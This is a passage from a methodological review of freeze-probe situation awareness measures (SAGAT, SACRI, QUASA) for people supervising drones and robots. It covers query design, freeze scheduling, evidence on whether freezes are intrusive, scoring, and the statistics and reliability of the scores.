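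Five forecasts are too few to judge an operator, because one unexpected event can change the average a lot. Asking for more forecasts during the same freeze helps less than it seems to, because the errors can share a cause, such as a storm that delays every drone.

Researchers do not appear to have used Brier scores for operators' forecasts in freeze studies of supervisory control. The closest practice is collecting confidence ratings. Wright and colleagues paused each mission six times and asked eight queries at each pause, two of them about the future. Participants rated their confidence in every answer on a five-point scale, but these ratings did not affect the awareness score, which added one point for each correct answer and subtracted one for each wrong answer. The 0-to-100 ratings that Gao and colleagues collected from drivers are closer to probabilities, but they did not concern the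 future.

A confidence rating of four out of five doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. Researchers could instead ask, "Out of 100 drones in this position, how many would finish on time?" Operators would need some practice with these questions, and each freeze would last longer.

### The Army's experiments with a robot's predictions

If operators struggle to predict what a robot will do, designers can have the robot display its own predictions. The US Army Research Laboratory tested this with a simulated ground robot that travels with a squad of soldiers. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, randomly assigned 45 students to three equal groups. Each student watched the robot's icon follow a fixed path through six scenarios and answered questions about it.

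The status group saw icons that turned green, yellow or red to show the state of the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications. The reasoning group also saw map zones that could help or endanger the robot, such as smooth ground or an area at risk of shelling. The projection group saw all of this, plus shading that marked uncertain zones and a second set of icons showing the robot's predicted condition at the end of the route.

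Boyce and colleagues report a score for each question without sorting the questions by level of awareness. By the usual definitions, six of the eight concern perception, two concern comprehension and none concerns projection.

| Question | Level | Status | Status and reasoning | Status, reasoning and projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green? | 1 | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which were last reduced? | 1 | 79% | 87% | 76% |
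| How many times have you stopped to answer questions? | 1 | 63% | 73% | 68% |
| When did the status last change? | 1 | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 1 | 61% | 88% | 89% |
| What type of hazard did the robot last cross? | 1 | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Which resource is the least concern? | 2 | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 2 | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The large differences are all in questions about hazards or the reasons for a loss of resources. The status group's display did not contain this information, so the correct answer for them was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues considered this unfair and left these questions out when comparing all three groups. They also dropped the question about stops for statistical reasons. The groups differed overall on the remaining four questions (p = .014), but their averages were 78, 78 and 76 percent, and no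 follow-up comparison was significant. The reasoning and projection groups did not differ significantly on the six questions used to compare them (p = .98).

The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the predictions helped, but it was unlikely to find any because no question was about the future. Each question came up eighteen times, so students in the projection group could have learned that the predictions didn't help answer them. When asked which parts of the display they found useful, twelve of the fifteen named the current status icons and none named the predicted ones. Boyce and colleagues considered the groups too small and thought the study was better suited to be a pilot.

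The researchers do not say whether they hid the display during the questions. They tested the students' working memory because the task required remembering information, which suggests that the display was hidden. The scores also suggest this, since students who could see the green icons should have named them almost perfectly. But asking how many hazard zones are "currently visible" would be odd with a blank screen. Readers therefore can't tell whether the scores reflect what students remembered or how well they read the display.

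Later experiments with the same robot gave mixed results. *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction With An Autonomous Robotic Agent* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2015) compared three amounts of information and found that more information did not improve awareness. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) tested sixty people and found that more information did improve awareness. Each participant used four displays: status alone; status and reasoning; status, reasoning and projections; and all three with uncertainty. A review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), gives the 2017 results by level, from SAGAT-style queries.

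Participants' perception did not differ between the displays. Adding projections to status and reasoning improved their comprehension, and they predicted the robot's future state better with projections than with either simpler display. Showing uncertainty as well had no further benefit.

This is better evidence that displayed predictions help than the 2015 experiment, because the queries covered the future. But the display gave the robot's projected use of resources and its time to the destination, so a participant could have answered some projection queries by remembering a number. Remembering the number may be enough when the robot is right. To find out whether operators can also predict for themselves, researchers could include missions in which the robot is wrong. Suppose the robot predicts arrival in six minutes, but the operator has seen mud ahead that is missing from its map. If she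 answers "six", she is probably repeating the display, but if she answers "ten" and a copy run forward takes ten minutes, she has made her own prediction.

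## Pausing the mission without disturbing the operator

Good queries are of little use if the operator can predict the freeze, or if the interruption changes how she runs the rest of the mission. Endsley gives practical advice on both problems in a paper in the conference proceedings *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995).

### From the briefing to the restart

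Researchers first explain the freezes, go through every query with the operators, and run practice missions with frequent freezes. Endsley found that three to five practice freezes are usually enough for operators to get comfortable with the procedure. Without this practice, the study's first freezes would partly measure confusion about the form. The researchers also tell operators that the mission comes before the queries and that they should guess when unsure. Endsley wants guesses because experienced people normally act on reasonable assumptions as well as on what they have seen. This conflicts with offering a "don't know" option, so researchers must choose one rule for everyone.

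A computer picks the freeze times at random before the mission. Endsley warns that participants notice if freezes come at regular times or accompany particular events, and can then prepare for them. For example, if the screens go blank only when a drone is in trouble, the operator can infer the trouble from the freeze.

At the chosen moment, the simulator stops every vehicle and clock and saves the state of the mission. Stopping everything takes care when parts of the simulation run as separate programs. If the route-planning software keeps running during a two-minute freeze, a drone may restart on a route the operator never had a chance to see. Battery drain, weather, incoming messages and countdown timers also have to stop.

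The researchers blank every display for the whole team at once and cover any maps or notes on the desk. Teammates answer the queries at the same time, without talking, and restart together. If they took turns, those still working would have longer to study the situation and would be running the mission without part of the team. Meanwhile, an expert observer answers any queries whose correct answers cannot be determined from the log.

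The operators mark the blank map first, then answer a random selection of the other queries. Endsley advises against asking only about whatever is most urgent at that moment, because operators would learn from the questions where to look when the mission resumes.

The freeze ends after a fixed time, whether or not everyone has finished answering. The displays return as they were, with the same windows open and the map at the same zoom. Keeping the mission paused for a few seconds after the displays return would help the operator find her place, but she could also use that time to correct what she had just got wrong, so any such pause should be short and the same for everyone. Nobody tells her how well she did until the study is over.

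Researchers can't pause a mission while real drones are in the air. Endsley suggests that one pilot could answer queries aloud while another flies, but urges extreme caution. Bell and Waag, writing in Garland and Endsley's volume, rejected freezes for fighter pilots because they needed a measure that would also work in real aircraft. Researchers could instead record a real mission and freeze the recording. Researchers in the nuclear industry did this with videotapes of a control room, though Endsley notes that people who only watch may have different awareness from people doing the job.

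### Limits on number, spacing and length

Endsley's informal rule is not to freeze the mission in the first three to five minutes, because operators need time to build a picture of the situation. An earlier freeze would mostly test how well they remembered the briefing.

She also keeps freezes at least a minute apart. She gives no reason for this figure, but it suits the drone mission because a drone usually flies far enough in a minute that operators can't score by repeating the position they marked at the last freeze. Longer gaps are better still, because they give operators time to get back into the mission.

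Endsley knew of no upper limit on the number of freezes, but her own evidence covers at most three in a 15-minute trial. More freezes would give operators more hints about what matters and interrupt the mission more. But De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, point out that a few samples give an imprecise estimate of a person's average awareness and miss its faster changes.

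Two minutes is a sensible maximum for a freeze, because Endsley found no harm to later performance from freezes of up to that length. Her memory study used longer pauses, but it measured how well pilots retained the answers, not how smoothly they resumed the mission. Fixing the length also keeps comparisons fair. If each freeze lasted until the operator had answered every query, people using a confusing interface might take longer and so be interrupted for longer.

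### A schedule for a 20-minute mission

Suppose researchers want three two-minute freezes in a 20-minute drone mission. They rule out the first five minutes so that operators can settle in, and the last five so that answers about the next five minutes can be checked before the mission ends. A computer draws three random times between minutes 5 and 15, and draws again if any two are less than a minute apart. One draw gives 6:10, 9:25 and 14:40.

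| Time in the room | Mission clock | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–6:10 | 0:00–6:10 | The operator supervises the drones |
| 6:10–8:10 | Stopped at 6:10 | First freeze |
| 8:10–11:25 | 6:10–9:25 | The mission continues |
| 11:25–13:25 | Stopped at 9:25 | Second freeze |
| 13:25–18:40 | 9:25–14:40 | The mission continues |
| 18:40–20:40 | Stopped at 14:40 | Third freeze |
| 20:40–26:00 | 14:40–20:00 | The mission continues to the end, and the last five-minute predictions come due at 19:40 |

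The next operator gets a new set of randomly drawn freeze times, perhaps 5:20, 12:05 and 13:30, so that the first operator can't tell her when to expect them. Researchers comparing two interfaces can use each set of times once with each interface. Otherwise, one interface might by chance get more of its freezes at hectic moments.

If every mission has three freezes, an operator still learns from her first mission that she can relax after the third. Varying the number between two and four mostly prevents this. Four freezes in 20 minutes is the same rate as three in 15, so this stays within the rate that Endsley tested.

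Twenty operators with three freezes each provide 60 freezes per interface, or about six per minute if they are spread over ten minutes. If a drone fails at minute 11 and the researchers care most about the minute that follows, they will have only about six sets of answers from it. Endsley suggests sorting the answers afterwards by what was happening at each freeze. Researchers who need more answers can add freezes after the failure, provided that enough others occur at quiet moments.

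Endsley found that 30 to 60 samples of each query per design were adequate in studies where every participant used every design. The twenty operators provide exactly 60 if they answer every query at every freeze. But the nine drone queries require more than thirty separate answers, which leaves less than four seconds for each in a two-minute freeze. Asking each query in only half the freezes would yield 30 samples of it, the bottom of Endsley's range.

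If half the answers are correct, the 95 percent margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way with 60 independent answers and about 18 points with 30. The true margins are probably wider, because answers from the same operator tend to be similar.

To get back to 60 samples per query, researchers could recruit 40 operators, have each of the 20 fly two missions per interface, or cut the list of queries. They could also ask for the map every time, since later queries refer to the operator's marks on it, and ask only half of the other queries. A computer should balance the selection across operators, because random selection could easily leave one query with 23 samples and another with 37.

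### Experiments with fighter pilots

The main evidence that freezes are harmless first came from the companion to Endsley's memory study. In that companion study, one, two or three freezes per battle, lasting 30, 60 or 120 seconds, had no significant effect on kills or losses.

The pilots might still have behaved differently because they knew a freeze could come. For example, they might have spent more time memorizing the radar picture, even in battles that ran without a stop. Endsley tested this in a later experiment, which she describes in Garland and Endsley's volume. Six former military fighter pilots each flew fifteen simulated missions alone against four computer-controlled aircraft. Before five of these missions, Endsley told them she would measure only their performance. Before the other ten, she told them a freeze might occur, and in half of those the simulator stopped once, at a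 random moment, for two minutes.

The pilots shot down almost the same number of aircraft in all three conditions (p = .861). Their own losses were slightly higher when they expected a freeze that did not occur, but the difference was not significant (p = .223). They later said they had ignored the information about freezes. Endsley concluded that freezes do not intrude on performance.

The results cannot establish that. A difference in losses this large would arise fairly often by chance if freezes had no effect, but it could also arise if freezes did moderate harm. Suppose pilots normally lose their aircraft in 30 percent of missions. With 30 missions in each condition, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two conditions is about 23 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a rise in losses from 30 to 40 percent. Narrowing the margin to five points would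 take about 650 missions per condition, even if the missions were independent, which is doubtful because six pilots flew all of them.

Researchers who want to show that freezes are harmless should decide beforehand how much harm they would tolerate, such as a five-point rise in losses, and then check whether the data rule out anything worse. A non-significant result alone does not rule out greater harm.

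A fighter pilot in combat is also much busier than most people who supervise automation. An operator whose four drones have flown themselves uneventfully for ten minutes may be daydreaming when the screens go blank. The freeze could make her alert again and remind her to check the batteries. She might then do better than she would have without the freeze, but it would still have been intrusive. Endsley's experiments with pilots provide little evidence of how often this happens.

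### Experiments that found a cost

McGowan and Banbury (2004) got a different result with a hazard perception test, in which people watch traffic scenes and try to spot developing hazards. According to de Winter and colleagues, people performed worse when queries interrupted the test than when it ran without interruption. The experiment also tried to separate the effect of the interruption from that of the questions, which can direct attention towards things that matter later.

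The choice of measure may explain much of the disagreement with Endsley. A traffic hazard can develop within seconds, so someone who is slow to resume after a pause may miss it. Kills and losses accumulate over a whole battle, so a pilot has time to recover from a slow restart.

Studies of ordinary interruptions suggest how slow the restart might be. In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton found that people took 3.8 seconds to resume a complex task after an interruption, compared with 1.9 seconds between actions without interruption. An extra two seconds would hardly affect whether all four drones got home, but it could badly distort a measure of how quickly the operator responds to an alarm just after the restart.

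During some interruptions, unlike in a freeze, the situation keeps changing. Wilson, Farrell and colleagues (2016), in *On the Nature of Interruptions in Complex Dynamic Tasks*, had 60 people direct simulated air traffic. In one condition, the screen went blank for 27 seconds while the traffic kept moving. In another, participants spent the 27 seconds on a demanding memory task. After either interruption, participants took longer to deal with an aircraft conflict they had put off earlier.

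The memory task did not lengthen the delay, although it should have stopped people from rehearsing their plans. Wilson and colleagues therefore suspect that the delay came mainly from having to reorient to a changed display. The interruptions did not affect whether participants remembered to use an unusual key for one aircraft about a minute later. They made errors 31 percent of the time on average, with or without an interruption. The participants were students with limited training, so experienced controllers might recover faster.

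If operators are disrupted mainly because the picture changes while the screen is blank, freezing every vehicle should disrupt them less than blanking the screen while the simulation keeps running. Freezing may still cause some disruption. In *The Chronic Detrimental Impact of Interruptions in a Simulated Submarine Track Management*, Loft, Sadler and colleagues (2015) brought people back from an interruption to essentially the same display and still found lasting harm, although they had thought this might prevent it.

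The person's activity during the gap may matter too. *The effects of brief visual interruption tasks on drivers' ability to resume* (2016) describes drivers who saw a hazard, lost sight of it for two seconds, then saw it again. Those who did another task during the gap were worse at anticipating the hazard than those who only lost their view. This seems to conflict with the result from Wilson and colleagues, although a two-second gap in driving and a 27-second gap in air traffic control place quite different demands on people. Queries about the drones may do less harm than an unrelated task because they keep the operator thinking about the mission.

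Other researchers interrupt people in order to reduce their awareness. In *Situation awareness recovery*, participants watched short videos of someone doing a supervisory control task, and the researchers interrupted some of them to study how people regain awareness.

Even if freezes disrupt operators, they have little effect on a comparison between two interfaces when the disruption is the same for both. The disruption matters more when one interface makes interruptions easier to handle. Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015) compared two aids for recovering from interruptions in simulated maritime command, one designed to help people keep track of events over time and the other to help them detect changes. If researchers used freezes to compare an interface that had such an aid with one that didn't, the aid might help operators recover from the freezes themselves. The researchers would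 then overestimate how useful the aid is in uninterrupted missions.

### What the reviews conclude

In a 2021 review, Endsley counted 11 studies that tested whether SAGAT freezes harmed performance, and none found that they did. Endsley must either have omitted McGowan and Banbury's experiment or interpreted its results differently.

Eleven such results are much better evidence than one. If freezes did enough harm that each study had a 30 percent chance of detecting it, the chance that all eleven would miss it is about 2 percent. If the harm were slighter and each study had only a 10 percent chance, that figure rises to 31 percent. The eleven results therefore make substantial harm unlikely but leave slight harm quite possible. This reasoning assumes that the studies were independent and that researchers were as willing to publish findings of harm as findings of no harm.

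Other reviewers disagree about whether freezes are intrusive. Orique and Despins (2018) reviewed measures used in healthcare and agreed with Endsley that freezes do not affect performance. Cooper and colleagues (2013), also writing about healthcare, warned that freezes may harm performance and alter awareness. Cheng and Esmaeili (2024), whose review covers construction, judged SAGAT intrusive.

Researchers partly disagree about what counts as intrusion. Endsley looked for effects on performance and workload, while others also consider changes in awareness and the disruption of stopping real, safety-critical work. A freeze could change what the operator monitors over the next ten minutes without affecting the mission's results. De Winter and colleagues argue that both performance and awareness after a freeze "almost certainly" differ from what they would have been without one. That is hard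 to dispute, but it leaves open whether the difference is large enough to matter.

Researchers can check whether freezes have large effects in their own studies. Endsley advises running half the trials without freezes if performance matters as well as awareness. In the drone study, each operator could fly one mission with freezes and one without, in random order. Researchers would compare how many drones got home and when each search finished. They would also compare how quickly operators gave their first command after a restart with how quickly they responded at similar moments in the uninterrupted mission. Researchers should tell some operators in advance that a mission will have no freezes, because expecting one may change how operators behave.

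## Scoring the answers

After the last mission, the researchers have each operator's answers and a log of the true state of the mission at every freeze. They score each answer separately. Suppose the operator from the opening example marked the four drones 120, 1,400, 310 and 260 metres from their true positions. With a tolerance band of 500 metres, three marks are correct and the second is wrong. She also named the wrong drone as the next to arrive.

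A query's score is the number of correct answers divided by the number requested. An operator who gets three of four positions right and the one arrival answer wrong scores 75 percent for position and 0 percent for arrival. A level's score combines the queries at that level, and an overall score combines all the queries. Both depend on the weighting. Across these two queries, the operator scores 60 percent if every answer counts equally and 37.5 percent if every query does. In the full set of nine drone queries, the arrival query supplies one of 33 answers (leaving out the labels on the map), so it carries 3 percent of the weight under the first method and 11 percent under the second. Researchers should choose the weighting before they see the data.

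Researchers also need a rule for unanswered queries. Endsley, in Garland and Endsley's volume, counts a query as wrong if the operator was asked it but didn't answer, and ignores queries that were not asked at that freeze. This rule is simple to apply when a computer presents the queries one by one. If the operator gets them all on one sheet and writes too slowly to finish, the unanswered queries count as wrong even if she knew the answers. Varying the order of the queries that follow the map at least spreads this loss among them.

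### What an overall score can hide

Suppose researchers compare two displays and ask operators for each vehicle's position and next waypoint, the next point on its route.

| Query | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle position | 90% | 70% |
| Next waypoint | 60% | 80% |
| Average | 75% | 75% |

Display A is much better for knowing where the vehicles are, and display B is much better for knowing where they are going, but their average scores are about the same. A designer who saw only the averages might pick the cheaper display. With both rows to look at, the designer might instead add B's route lines to A's map.

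Scoring by level would show the difference here, because position belongs to level 1 and the next waypoint to level 3. It would not show a difference between two queries at the same level, such as altitude and range in Endsley's evaluation of a three-dimensional display.

In her 2021 review, Endsley compared how often SAGAT studies detected a difference in awareness that the researchers expected. The rate was 91 percent for studies that scored by query, 92 percent for those that scored by level, and 81 percent for those that used an overall score. This fits the example, but she was comparing different studies rather than three ways of scoring the same answers. The studies that used an overall score may have been smaller or less careful. And a study that tests nine queries has nine chances to find a difference by luck. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since scoring by level involves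 only three tests and did just as well.

Researchers still commonly combine all the answers into one overall score. *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* summed the answers to 38 queries from a flight simulator. *Virtual reality simulation with eye-tracking feedback versus mannequin-based training for situational awareness*, a trial of trauma training, used seven queries about perception, four about comprehension and six about projection, and gave a total score out of 17. Perception makes up 41 percent of that total and comprehension 24 percent simply because there are more questions about perception.

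### How much uncertainty a percentage carries

If 70 percent of 60 independent answers to a query are correct, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60), or about 6 percentage points. The 95 percent margin is about twice that, so the true rate could plausibly be between 58 and 82 percent.

Answers from the same operator are rarely independent. If 20 operators each answer at three freezes, they give 60 answers, but an operator who watches the batteries closely before the first freeze will probably do so before the third. Researchers express this similarity as a correlation, *r*, between answers from the same operator. The effective number of answers is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of answers per operator.

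Suppose the correlation is 0.2 and the query covers all four drones, so each operator gives 12 answers and the study collects 240. The divisor is 3.2, which leaves the equivalent of 75 independent answers. The standard error is 5.3 points, compared with 3.0 if the correlation is ignored. Each additional freeze would reduce the standard error by less than the one before. With 20 operators and this correlation, no number of freezes could provide the equivalent of more than 100 independent answers, so a researcher who needs more precision has to recruit more operators.

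In 1995, Endsley recommended either applying an arcsine transformation to the percentages and then using analysis of variance, or using a chi-square test or Cochran's Q. An ordinary chi-square test treats every answer as independent, so it overstates the evidence when operators answer repeatedly. Cochran's Q allows for repeated answers but requires a complete set from each operator, which researchers won't have if they ask a random selection of queries.

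A mixed-effects logistic model avoids both problems. It estimates the probability *p* that an answer is correct:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + display + query + (display × query) + operator

The left side is the log odds, which can take any value while *p* stays between 0 and 1. The operator term is an adjustment for each person, modeled as a random draw from a population of operators. If a typical operator has a 70 percent chance of answering a query correctly, one whose adjustment is +0.5 has a 79 percent chance, and one whose adjustment is −0.5 has a 59 percent chance. This term accounts for some of the similarity between answers from the same operator, so the model doesn't treat 240 answers as if each came from a different person. Researchers can add a similar term for each freeze, since a hectic moment makes every query harder to answer. They can also let the effect of the display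 differ between operators.

The display × query term is essential here, though easy to leave out. Without it, the model estimates only one average effect for the display, which would be close to zero in the example of displays A and B.

The query term matters because some queries are much harder than others, so an operator who happened to draw easy queries would look more aware than one who drew hard ones. In *Sampling error and other statistical problems with query-based situation awareness measures*, Landry and Yoo (2012) used computer simulations to study the effects of asking only a sample of the possible queries. Sampling made statistical tests less likely to detect a real difference, and assuming that all queries were equally difficult could be misleading.

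Researchers can also estimate each query's discrimination, which is how well it separates high scorers from low scorers. *Development of Situation Awareness Scale for Nurse Anesthetist Students* describes 48 queries that fit a model with two numbers per query, its difficulty and its discrimination. That makes 96 numbers to estimate from 136 students, so the values for individual queries are probably imprecise.

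### Testing many queries

Scoring each query separately avoids hiding effects but produces more false positives. If two displays are equally good and researchers test nine unrelated queries at the usual 5 percent threshold, they have a 37 percent chance of finding at least one significant difference. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.56 percent.

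This protection makes real differences harder to detect. With 60 independent answers behind each percentage, the difference between displays A and B has a p-value of about .006 for position and .017 for the next waypoint. Neither difference would be significant if the researchers were testing all nine queries, but both would be if they had named these two in advance as the ones that mattered, because the threshold would then be .025. They could still report the results for the other seven as leads for a later study.

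In *Debriefing Approaches for High-Fidelity Simulations and Outcomes Related to Clinical Judgment*, Lavoie, Pepin and colleagues followed 120 nursing students who treated simulated patients and answered queries with the monitors hidden. After a simulation, some students were debriefed through guided reflection and others assessed their own performance. The researchers then repeated a scenario about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They excluded queries that most students already answered correctly and tested 14 others in each group, with a significance threshold of 0.004. The reflection group improved significantly on six queries, including blood pressure and level of consciousness, and the self-assessment group improved on one.

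Each test compared a group with itself before and after the debriefing, so the results don't show that reflection worked better. One group's improvement can be statistically significant while the other's narrowly misses significance, even if the two groups improved by nearly the same amount. The students also worked in teams of about six around one simulated patient, so teammates' answers were probably related. A mixed model with terms for the team and for the difference in improvement between the groups would have tested directly whether reflection worked better.

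### Correcting for guesses

The standard correction for guessing assumes that people either know the answer or guess at random among *k* options:

corrected score = (observed score − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Correcting for guessing lowers an observed score of 70 percent to 60 percent on a question with four answer options, 55 percent with three, and 40 percent on a true-or-false question. The correction also increases uncertainty, so with four options a standard error of 6 points becomes 8.

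The correction makes queries with different numbers of options easier to compare. It adds little to a comparison of two displays on the same query, because it multiplies the difference and its standard error by the same factor.

The formula's assumption that operators either know the answer or guess blindly is also doubtful. An operator who knows that two of the four drones are far from their search areas will guess between the other two and be right half the time. The formula treats her partial knowledge as a mixture of full knowledge and blind luck. Endsley encourages operators to guess and sets no penalty for wrong guesses.

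Some researchers subtract points for wrong answers instead, as Wright and colleagues did in their study of a robot's mistakes. Subtracting one point per error cancels the average gain from random guessing between two options. With four options, a random guess would lose half a point on average, so an operator who would otherwise guess would do better to leave the answer blank.

### SACRI: noticing changes without inventing them

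An operator can also score well by leaning towards one kind of answer. The Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), which Collier and Follesø describe in Garland and Endsley's volume, separates this tendency from real knowledge. Researchers at the Halden laboratory in Norway adapted it from SAGAT for nuclear power plants, where operators follow slow changes in levels, pressures and temperatures. Its 105 questions cover how each of 35 such readings has changed recently, how it compares with normal, and how it will change over the next few minutes. At each freeze, a computer picks 12 of the questions, and operators choose answers such as "increase", "same" or "decrease".

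The researchers compare the answers with the plant's logs. Reporting a significant change that occurred is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a change that did not occur is a false alarm, and reporting no change when none occurred is a correct rejection. It is unclear how to score an operator who reports a rise when the level has fallen. She has noticed a change, but counting her answer as a hit would ignore an error that could lead her to adjust the plant in the wrong direction.

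The scoring uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. From the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F*, researchers calculate a score called A′, which is 0.5 for someone who can't tell changes from steady readings and 1 for someone who always can. When *H* is at least as large as *F*:

A′ = 0.5 + (*H* − *F*)(1 + *H* − *F*) / (4*H*(1 − *F*))

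Signal detection researchers call this ability "sensitivity". Elsewhere in the situational awareness literature, "sensitivity" usually means how often a measure detects an expected difference between conditions, so "discrimination" is a safer word for what A′ measures.

Suppose two drone supervisors each answer 40 questions about whether readings such as signal strength and motor temperature have changed. One readily reports changes and has a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 40 percent. The other reports a change only when she is fairly sure, and has a hit rate of 60 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent.

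| Supervisor | Correct if 10 of 40 readings changed | Correct if 20 changed | Correct if 30 changed | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to report changes | 65% | 70% | 75% | 0.79 |
| Cautious | 75% | 70% | 65% | 0.79 |

Suppose two supervisors are equally good at telling changed readings from steady ones, but one is cautious about reporting a change and the other reports changes readily. The percentage correct will favour the cautious supervisor in a quiet mission and the other in an eventful one, so a researcher who compared them in only one kind of mission would wrongly conclude that one was better at detecting changes. Neither tendency is always better. If checking a drone takes five seconds and missing a fault could destroy it, frequent false alarms are acceptable.

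The early evidence for SACRI is encouraging but comes from very few people. In one experiment, researchers ranked six laboratory staff by competence beforehand, and the ranking closely matched their A′ scores (absolute correlation 0.81, p = .05). In another, a licensed crew scored higher than unlicensed staff.

Collier and Follesø also tested whether SACRI could detect a change in an alarm display. Across all six people, scores differed little between a list of alarms that kept updating and one that had stopped. But among the three more qualified people, the average A′ fell from 0.81 to 0.62 when a stopped list started updating again. The researchers had not expected a working list to reduce awareness, and suggested that it might have given these people too much detail. The result may be real, but it was the only significant one among four comparisons of small groups.

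A′ is also unstable when calculated from a single freeze. If six of the 12 questions concern readings that changed, one extra hit raises the hit rate by 17 percentage points. Pooling answers from several freezes gives a more stable score.

### QUASA: knowing how much you know

*Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)* (McGuinness, 2004) describes a method that adds confidence ratings to signal detection scoring. People read statements about the situation, mark each as true or false, and rate their confidence in each answer. Accepting a true statement is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. Subtracting the proportion of correct answers from average confidence gives a calibration score, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence.

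Suppose three drone operators each judge ten true statements and ten false ones, such as "The second drone is heading directly for its search area." Each operator accepts nine of the true statements and four of the false ones, and so gets 15 of 20 right. They give their confidence in each answer as the probability that it is correct.

| Operator | Correct | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Calibration score |
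|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 95% | 95% | 95% | +0.20 |
| Second | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Third | 75% | 80% | 60% | 75% | 0 |

The first operator is overconfident and may act on a false belief without checking it. The other two have perfect calibration scores, but only the third tends to know which of her answers may be wrong, so she is more likely to recheck the drone she is mistaken about. Researchers should therefore compare operators' confidence in right and wrong answers, as well as looking at their average confidence. McGuinness proposed a related analysis that treats the correctness of an operator's own answer as a second signal to detect. If operators rate their confidence as probabilities, researchers can also use the Brier score.

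McGuinness applied QUASA to a military planning exercise in 2003 with players in five countries. Every two hours, the players judged whether five statements about a fictional crisis were true. His team wrote equal numbers of true and false statements, asked outsiders to guess from the wording alone which were true, and rewrote any whose wording revealed the answer. By the end, 45 people had judged at least 100 statements each.

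One national team was readier than the other four to answer "true". It accepted 81 percent of the true statements (its hit rate), compared with an average of 68 percent for the others, but it also accepted 45 percent of the false statements, the highest rate of any team. Ranking the teams by hit rate alone would make this one look the most aware, even though all five teams got about 71 percent of their answers right.

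The same team appeared to be the most underconfident, with a calibration score of −0.26, but this is harder to believe. The players rated their confidence from "very low" to "very high", and McGuinness converted these ratings to numbers. The team's accuracy and calibration score imply an average confidence of roughly 45 percent, but anyone less than 50 percent confident in a true-or-false answer should switch to the other one. The conversion probably created some of the apparent underconfidence. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in a 1997 driving study, which McGuinness also describes, by asking for confidence between 50 and 100 percent. In that study, older drivers were slightly less accurate than younger ones and distinctly overconfident.

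### Whether the scores are reliable

Reliability is the extent to which a measure gives consistent results. Researchers most often report internal consistency, which is how strongly people who do well on some queries also do well on the others. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For right-or-wrong answers to *k* queries, it takes a form called KR-20:

KR-20 = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the queries' variances / variance of the total score)

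If the queries are unrelated, the variance of the total score equals the sum of the variances of the individual queries, and the result is zero. If people who get one query right tend to get the rest right, the result approaches 1. Test developers commonly look for a result of at least 0.70.

Freeze queries often have low internal consistency. Priambodo, Nurhamsyah and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-based education promoting situation awareness in undergraduate nursing students*, report values from 0.373 to 0.723 in one nursing study. Lavoie and colleagues found values from 0.43 to 0.69 across their scenarios, using 31 queries from Lavoie et al., *Testing nursing students' clinical judgment in a patient deterioration simulation scenario*, that had a value of 0.64 in an earlier trial. Ghaderi, Esmaeili and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, rated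 SAGAT's internal consistency as insufficient in one study and indeterminate in another, and considered the evidence very low quality in both cases.

*Situational awareness, relational coordination and integrated care delivery to hospitalized elderly*, a study of Dutch hospitals, reports a much higher alpha of 0.92. The researchers called their questionnaire SAGAT, but they scored its nine items on a scale from 0 to 5 instead of marking answers right or wrong, so the alpha does not measure the reliability of freeze queries.

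Queries about a mission can have low internal consistency (a low alpha) and still measure awareness correctly, because they cover separate facts that compete for attention. The questions in a vocabulary test, by contrast, are all supposed to measure the same ability. An operator who spends a minute studying the batteries may know the charge levels perfectly but lose track of the positions. This trade-off makes answers to the two kinds of query negatively related, which lowers alpha. Alpha also falls when nearly everyone gets a query right, because the query no longer distinguishes between people. In the sepsis scenario, about half the queries were this easy.

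But ambiguous wording and random guessing also lower alpha, so a low value can't be used to tell a bad query from a good query about a separate fact. Collier and Follesø found no significant correlation between scores for the past, present and future, and took this as evidence that SACRI measures separate components of awareness. They were perhaps too quick to choose the favourable explanation, because with about a dozen pairs of scores, even a correlation of 0.5 would not have been significant.

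Repeating the measurement is more informative. Endsley and Bolstad found high reliability in 1994 when people took part in two sets of simulated missions, but they tested only four people, too few to establish much. Lavoie and colleagues tested far more students, who repeated the sepsis scenario with small changes on the same day. Their total scores correlated at 0.82, even though the queries in the second run had a KR-20 of only 0.43, so a total can evidently be repeatable despite low internal consistency. Some of that agreement between runs may come from students remembering their earlier answers.

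The correlations between scenarios ranged from −0.11 to 0.44. A student who was highly aware of a bleeding patient was no more likely than others to be aware of one with sepsis. One possible reason is that, when answering the projection queries, students tended to predict in every scenario that blood pressure and oxygen would fall while heart rate and breathing rate rose. This was right for bleeding and sepsis but wrong for a head injury, so the same predictions scored well in two scenarios and poorly in the third.

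These results are a strong argument against using one mission to certify an operator or rank a group of trainees. They matter less when researchers compare displays, because a display can improve everyone's awareness by the same amount even if the ranking of operators changes from mission to mission. Researchers still need to test several different missions, because a display that helps in one may not help in others.

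## What the method has found in the supervision of robots and drones

Automation could raise or lower a supervisor's awareness. If software chooses the drones' routes, she has more time to watch the map but less reason to. Researchers have used blanked displays to find out which effect is stronger, and whether operators with greater awareness also get better results.

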